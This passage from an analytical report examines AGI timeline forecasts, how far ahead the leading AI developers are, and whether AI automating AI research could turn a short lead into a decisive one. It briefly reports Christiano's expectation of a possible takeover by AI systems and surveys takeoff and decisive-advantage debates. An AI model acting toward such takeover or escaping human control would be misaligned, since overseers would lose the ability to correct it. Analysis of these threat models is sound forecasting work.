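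Estimates of the "today" figure vary widely. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4 in the spring of 2026. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation takes nearly nine doublings and gives the spring of 2030. Disagreement about the current speed-up therefore moves the forecast by two years.

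Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating the time horizon and extrapolating company revenue each gave about the same date as this method. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

METR published its investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. It had spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of the company's models on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In what it called a guess, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It concluded that faster growth in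 training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these numbers to make a forecast for the AI Futures Project. If progress is 90% faster than before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. They extended recent trends in several ways and got dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

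These are the most aggressive detailed forecasts of any standing, and they have changed a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the much easier Automated Coder milestone had just moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028. The full model is the weakest part of the new forecast. As late as August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If the speed-up is real, the model was probably wrong somewhere, and the forecasters looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that fit the new number doesn't fix the model. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and they give later dates.

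Other people revised their views in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2014 doubted that a small team could outrun the rest of the world, now expects very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One story, cites experts who say superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, but 2027 is the early end of a range, and the experts may not expect it by then.

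These warnings all draw on the METR report. Mowshowitz presents the revisions by Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project as responses to it, and Lifland and colleagues call that report their single biggest source of evidence. If METR has misjudged one company's progress, they are all wrong too. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics have not changed their views.

### Surveys and insiders

Large surveys give much later dates, partly because they are older. In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The newest large survey, from December 2024, covers more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Its median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.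 Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have done this in September 2026 with the Navier-Stokes equations, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude, followed in November.

The surveys are most useful as a record of what AI researchers believed two or three years ago. One bad miss on mathematics doesn't refute the rest of a survey, but the researchers answered before it was clear how much the methods behind the recent advances could do, and they would probably answer differently now. Expertise in training neural networks also doesn't give them special knowledge of how quickly the whole field will move.

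The heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, expected it within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As an unusually hard test, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

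Digg reported on 25 November that Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, up from an earlier 50%. Legg estimates that "full AGI" would take three to six more years, which would put it between 2030 and 2033 if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027. Hassabis forecasts something very similar for 2028 to 2029, so two founders of the same laboratory differ by a couple of years even after allowing for definitions.

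Legg's 65% is for an AI that can do what most people can. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% has the same deadline but is for an AI that beats the best experts at nearly everything. An AI could easily reach the first level in 2027 without being close to the second.

### Arrival and effects

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this focus on capability is misplaced. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier called AI a "normal technology", one that changes society as electricity or the internet did, over decades and through many people's decisions. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to change its procedures, settle who is liable for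 mistakes and persuade its doctors. Rendall and colleagues cite other sceptics who similarly note that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

The evidence so far fits this quite well. Todd, who is not a sceptic, notes that forecasters generally expected, correctly, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. At the end of 2025, three years after chatbots became popular, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks.

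One reply is that AI research needs almost none of this slow change. An AI laboratory is about the easiest place to adopt AI. Its staff build the tools and can use a new model months before customers do, most of the work is already on computers, and no regulator has to approve a change in how an engineer writes code. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, if it is real, took about a year. On this view, capability could advance quickly inside a few laboratories while the wider economy changes little.

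That seems right, though incomplete, and it means that slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against an early date for AGI. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and this gap exists inside AI laboratories too. Most of the tests in METR's Anthropic estimate have clear goals and checkable results. The models failed completely at designing a useful evaluation, which is real AI research of a less checkable kind. The main question is how much of AI research depends on that kind of judgment, and whether AI can learn it quickly. If people remain necessary for a small but essential part of the work, they will slow down the rest.

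The slower view is a stronger objection to the later steps of the argument for decisive advantage than to this one. A developer can reach AGI without anyone else reorganising their work, but it can't turn AGI into an industrial economy or an army unless others do.

### How past forecasts have done

Early AI researchers were badly overconfident. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Others made similar predictions for decades. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that researchers are near the last obstacle. It is weaker evidence against current forecasts that rest on measured trends, which Simon did not have.

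By contrast, Todd compared recent predictions with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. The least accurate were the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did somewhat better. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

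In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her prediction already felt much too conservative.

A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. By August they had raised this estimate to 70–90%. The scenario also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it did. In mid-2025, some people thought that much larger training runs might soon bring a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had considered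 an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 fairly plausible, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

Todd's results are a good reason to move forecasts of coding and mathematics earlier, but a weaker reason to move AGI forecasts by the same amount, because nearly everything people underestimated was either a test with checkable answers or a sales figure. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about AI's judgment or its ability to learn on the job. The results also cover 18 months in which progress sped up, and an acceleration makes anyone who tends to predict early dates look accurate.

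Company leaders did rather well in Todd's comparison. They were only slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have been about right. They have strong reasons to predict AGI soon, since doing so attracts investors and staff and makes a company seem too important to ignore, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else. Their bias is a good reason to add some delay to their dates. A modest delay seems to have been enough for near-term products, but there is no track record from which to estimate the right delay for AGI.

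Independent forecasters have weaker financial motives, though frightening dates get them more attention. They also depend on the companies for information. The figures on how much AI speeds up programmers come largely from surveys of Anthropic's own staff, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the company's internal data. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it came out. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

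## How far ahead the leading developer is

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring publicly available AI model. OpenAI and Google were close behind, and the best Chinese model trailed by about three months. A decisive advantage would require one developer to have a real lead when general AI arrives, and these gaps look too small for that. But they compare only released models, and developers have better ones that outsiders rarely see.

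### How to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure the lead is to compare models' scores on the same day. On 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It is hard to say what a three-point gap means in practice. The index also changes over time. Fable 5 scored 60 in July and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tests.

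A gap is easier to picture in time than in points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a public closed model had first matched or beaten the score of each major open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached around 1 September. Kimi was therefore 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, 64 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends heavily on when the last release was.

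This method also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to catch up. The best public score on 3 December was 368, for Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody knows when Moonshot will match it. If the leader has just found something that is hard to copy, the method underestimates how long catching up will take.

Shares of compute, revenue and staff show what a developer can put into its next model, but they are a poor guide to how good its current one is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August, but revenue depends on the product as well as the model. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, though SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. According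 to the newsletter Interconnects, Moonshot reached that level with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI. Headcounts are also becoming less useful because they leave out the AI agents that now do part of the research.

### First place among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic was still first on 23 October, with Opus 5.5. Within a week, Google had taken first place on a new version of the index with Gemini 4 Carbon, "a large leap" over its model of two weeks earlier, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google had announced Carbon but not yet released it to the public. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index in November. By 3 December, Anthropic was in front again on Raschka's chart with Fable 5.2, though that chart uses the Progress Index and covers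 only public models. Allowing for those differences, first place went from Anthropic to Google and back in about six weeks.

The leading developer changes often because new models come out so frequently. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since AI agents became the main product in 2025, down from 120 days in the previous period and 213 days in the one before it. A developer that falls behind usually already has its next model well into development.

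The differences are also small enough that the ranking depends on the kind of work. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was very intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Opus 5.5. A year earlier, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, yet most experts date the start of useful agents to Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable.

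### Closed and open-weight models

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters because anyone with enough chips, including a rival state, can run an open one. On Raschka's measure, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon had released its weights only two days before.

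Several other groups measure the same gap. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a method like Raschka's to the Intelligence Index, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, nine public and eight private.

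| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
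| AISI | 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private tests | 8–10 |

Part of the spread is real, because open models are further behind in cybersecurity and in reasoning about images than in general ability. The difference between public and private tests is more worrying, because it suggests some of the apparent catching up comes from training on tasks that resemble the tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily do this with public benchmarks. Closed developers can do it too, but if everyone gained equally, the gap would be about the same on both kinds of test.

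### Why benchmarks belong to their era

Cloutier and colleagues give a deeper reason why estimates differ. People design a benchmark to separate the models of its time. Developers then improve their models until the best ones all score near the top, and the benchmark no longer separates them. An old benchmark makes followers look close to the leader, while a new one built around an ability that only the leader has makes them look far behind.

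One analysis divides the history of language models into three eras. The first, from 2022 to 2024, was about making models bigger, the second was about step-by-step reasoning, and the third, from 2025, is about agents. For each era, it compares models on the benchmarks people cared about at the time, with the best model's score set to 100. At the start of the first era, the leading open model was 35.8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the start of the second, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 12.1 points behind OpenAI's o1.

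DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. By Raschka's index, it had caught up with o1-preview when it was released in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. On SemiAnalysis's tests, no open model caught up until DeepSeek updated R1 in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

The timing of a measurement can matter just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around R1, a month later. Both could be right, because V3 belonged to the first era and R1 was a reasoning model. A single release can close most of a gap if it uses the method that improved the leader's models.

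In the agent era, an open model took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras give only two halvings, which is thin evidence for a trend. They also measure the time to match the first model of an era, and the leaders have moved on by then. When the updated R1 matched o1, OpenAI already had o3 and Google had Gemini 2.5 Pro. The halving shows that breakthroughs now spread faster, but not that the gap on any given day is heading for zero. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword used a chart of the gap to forecast a frontier-level open model for 3 December 2026. Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind on that day.

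### The United States and China

Since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, the figures above are also a rough guide to the gap between China and the US. In April the US government's AI testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have disappeared. Mozilla later put the gap for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

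The Axios headline goes too far. In the text ranking it cites, K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Raschka counts it as 95 days behind when its weights came out. The April estimate may not have been wrong, since it was about DeepSeek and a different Chinese company then did better. A country's lag is the lag of its best developer, and the best developer can change within months.

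The gap may have widened again since October. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index on 23 October and 11 to 12 points behind in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The change is probably due partly to the new version of the index and partly to newer American models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from three to six, because in November Washington and the American developers moved to cut off Chinese companies' access to chips and to the outputs of American models. That is one commentator's forecast, and it is too early to test.

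### Models that nobody outside has seen

A developer usually has a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished its model Mythos in mid-February 2026, in which case it would have waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, so on that assumption it came out 289 days, or more than nine months, after Anthropic finished training Mythos.

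That figure overstates Amazon's lag, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for a while before releasing it. The difference between the two developers' release delays distorts the public lag. If the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the public figure is three months too small. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that American developers spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot does, and reply that the delays used to be even longer. This is a fair defence of their claim that catch-up is getting faster, but we can't use it to work out how big the gap is today.

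A developer could also keep its best model for internal research and never sell it. This case would matter most to anyone worried about decisive advantage, but public rankings would not include the model.

The mathematical results that developers have published give a partial view of these private models. OpenAI's hundreds of October results came from a model it had not released. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on 21 October that Claude was "maybe not as good at proving theorems as the unreleased OpenAI model" (*Reading Messy Proofs*, Computational Complexity, 2026). But he could compare OpenAI's private model only with a Claude model that outsiders had seen. Five days earlier, a private Claude model had made a discovery that Anthropic had not yet announced when Fortnow wrote.

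### Two refutations of one hypothesis

The discovery concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. The formula is made of many clauses, all of which must be true, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the time required still grows exponentially with n.

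On 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn, however small c is.

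Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and OpenAI's work was independent and concurrent. Both results have Lean proofs.

Two developers' private models thus solved a famous 27-year-old problem at almost the same time. If either company had been six months ahead in this kind of mathematics and had tried the problem, its model would probably have found the algorithm long before the other's did. This near tie is better evidence about the frontier than any public ranking, because the rankings leave out private models. The order of announcements is weak evidence of who is ahead. OpenAI announced first, but Anthropic had already had the core of its proof for ten days.

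One coincidence is still weak evidence of equality. The two models started from the same published literature, which by then included OpenAI's hundreds of results from early October, so both may have reached the solution soon after it came within reach. People also notice the problems that two models solve and rarely count the ones that only one solves. The 372 problems that OpenAI's model solved were under 10% of those it had tried, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and nobody has published Claude's results on the same list. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI had not. A proper test would give both private models the same few thousand problems and the same budget. (Anthropic and OpenAI reported another case of separate discovery in December, in cryptography.)

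The refutation gives no information about Google or Moonshot, and it covers only work with checkable answers. But a rival with an equally good model would not have needed a large data centre to find the same algorithm. Claude needed 14 million output tokens, the units of text that a model writes, which would cost $280 at the public price of Claude Opus 5.5 that Willison's figures imply, $20 per million. An internal research model surely costs more to run, and the $280 excludes the cost of building it.

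### Compute changes more slowly

Model rankings can change in a week, but a large data centre takes much longer to build and fill with chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of the cooling units to work out how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12% across the interval. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

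This compares only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many, but Huawei does not do much better on national totals. By the end of March 2026, it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. That is roughly 690,000 H100s, or about three fifths of Colossus 2 alone, though it leaves out Huawei's weaker chips and all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei is set to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

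The gap in models is only three months despite the large gap in compute, partly because followers can copy much of what leaders do. Another reason is that benchmarks test one model at a time, while compute also determines how many copies a developer can run. A developer that matched Claude's score but could run only a tenth as many agents would be far less able to use its model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity.

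Compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. SpaceX owns the largest data centre, but none of the models at the top of these rankings is its own. (Owning chips and using them are different things, of course, since companies rent computing capacity to each other.)

### Whether anyone is more than a few months ahead

The leading developer is probably not far ahead. Among public models, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google appears to be only weeks, and Google interrupted it as recently as October. Even Moonshot, with far less money and compute, is only about three months behind on general tests, though private tests suggest that open models like Moonshot's may be further behind.

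A hidden lead is possible, since developers have kept finished models private for four to seven months. But the leader's rivals have private models too, and the two refutations make it less likely that either OpenAI or Anthropic has a long lead over the other, at least in mathematics. There is less evidence about Google's private models, although *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Google also began producing new proofs in November.

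Groups of developers have longer leads than single companies do. American developers as a whole are months ahead of Chinese ones, and their advantage in compute will probably last for years. No single American company can count on that advantage against its American rivals, because they share it. In Bostrom's example, the leader was six months ahead of its nearest follower, a longer lead than any developer appears to have today. A lead of a few weeks would be decisive only if progress became much faster than it is now.

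## Whether AI that does AI research would widen the lead

Progress could become much faster if AI took over AI research. Better AI would help build still better AI, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. A developer that started this loop a few weeks before its rivals might end up far ahead, depending on whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker and whether the rivals are also in the loop.

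### From Good's argument to a growth model

Machines that could design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But if the first redesign doubled a machine's ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the machine would never be more than three times as able as it was at the start.

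In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson treat this as a question about the rate of progress. They imagine AI that can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing the answers. They hold compute fixed, so all progress has to come from software, meaning better network designs, training methods, data and tools. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes similar feedback loops for chip design and chip production, but the software loop could run fastest because it doesn't require building factories.

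Eth and Davidson expect a jump in speed as soon as such AI exists, since developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let S be software efficiency, or how much AI work of a given quality a developer gets from its chips, and let R be all the research effort anyone has put in so far. The number r is how many times S doubles when R doubles:

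S ∝ R^r

To double S, a developer has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. But if AI does the research, doubling S also doubles how much research the same chips do in a month. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

This is less than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1, in which case progress speeds up with every round. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

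| r | New effort, compared with the last doubling | Time, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% more | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% less | 38 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 29% less | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. For any r above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (21 months if r is 2), which can't be right. Software efficiency must have a limit, so r has to fall as developers approach it, and nobody knows how far away the limit is.

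### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, if efficiency doubled every ten months while cumulative effort doubled every twelve, r would be 1.2. Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and concluded that r is probably above 1.

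Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and the loop would fizzle out almost at once. At 3.6, each doubling would take 39% less time than the last. They think there is about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

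The two papers aren't independent evidence, because both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. The method may also overstate how much progress came from adding researchers, because the compute they had for experiments was growing at the same time. If so, r would be lower for a developer whose compute stayed fixed.

### What happens to a three-month lead

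As progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months becomes a wider gap in capability. If the follower is always L months behind and capability doubles every d months, the leader is better by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a three-month lead, a developer's AI would be 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every six months, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and 64 times as capable if it doubles about every two weeks.

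Progress would have to accelerate sharply for the lead to widen much, so the effect is modest if r is only slightly above 1. Suppose both developers go through the loop in the table three months apart, and the first doubling takes six months. Over ten doublings, the leader's advantage grows from 1.4 times to 2.6 times if r is 1.2, and to about 32 times if r is 2. If r is 0.7, the advantage shrinks, and the leader ends up only 2% ahead.

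The initial jump in speed could matter more than r. Suppose replacing human researchers with AI immediately made progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling took three weeks instead of six months. The leader would then go through at least four doublings before its rival automated anything, and would be at least 16 times ahead.

These factors measure software efficiency rather than power. A developer whose software is eight times as efficient can run eight times as many AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips. A rival without that efficiency gain could match the number by using eight times as many chips.

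### Gradual progress and decisive leads

Long before there was much evidence, people disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. In a 2008 blog debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued that an AI able to improve its own software would use each gain to find the next. A single project could then go from unremarkable to overwhelming before anyone else caught up. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence depends on a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, rather than on one thing that a project could suddenly figure out. Most of these come from small innovations by many different groups, which sell to and copy each other. Hanson therefore expected even very fast growth to spread across a large part of the world economy, as industrial growth did.

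Paul Christiano took a position between them. He expected AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden leap, so other projects would have AI nearly as good as the best. He thought this would prevent a decisive advantage. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on the dispute, suggests his reason was that the runners-up could use their own AI to fight back fairly effectively. Christiano now expects much faster progress than he once did, but that alone doesn't refute his point about runners-up.

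Gradual progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an earlier forecast by Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the forecast, AI becomes far better than people within another year. A government that took two years to respond would miss most of this change.

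Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden leap. A country thirty years ahead of its enemies in industrial technology could usually defeat them. If something like the Industrial Revolution happened 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years of progress would take between three years and about four months, so a lead of that length might be enough, according to a summary of AI Impacts' article. The leader could make its lead last by keeping its innovations secret. By this reckoning, the gap of about three months between the best American and Chinese models would equal 25 years of industrial progress at 100 times the speed, but only two and a half years at 10 times.

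Hanson and Christiano object that the lead may itself shrink in calendar time. If copying speeds up as much as invention does, a lead that would once have lasted thirty years shrinks to a few months, and the leader gains nothing from the faster pace. According to the summary, the argument fails if leaks become ten or more times as frequent. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of his key arguments had been "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version. Leaving aside the kind of intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, the remaining claim is conditional. If rivals stay the same number of months behind while everything accelerates, even a short lead could become decisive.

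As of 2026, events have been closer to what Hanson and Christiano expected. Several companies are using AI to do AI research, and they keep overtaking one another. But Kokotajlo's argument is about a period when technology in general advances at least ten times as fast as usual, and that period hasn't started.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most evidence about this. Its *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and looking after training runs, from research, which is more about deciding what to do. Infobae reports that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, and the amount of code each engineer contributes per day has risen 45-fold since 2024 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026).

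Anthropic's engineers are certainly not 45 times as productive. When writing code with AI takes almost no effort, people write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. For this reason, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate from the growth in code how much faster researchers are really working. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that other work, code output can't more than double however fast the coding gets. A 45-fold rise means people are using code in new ways, wasting much of it, or both.

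The share of research and development that Claude led is a better measure, because it covers more than code. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share so the public can see how far AI is building its own successors. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses only a few months of data, and the last tasks to automate may well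 be the hardest.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is the best outside evidence that the loop has begun. But METR also found, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life". AI at this stage seems closer to a very good assistant than to the automated researchers in Eth and Davidson's model.

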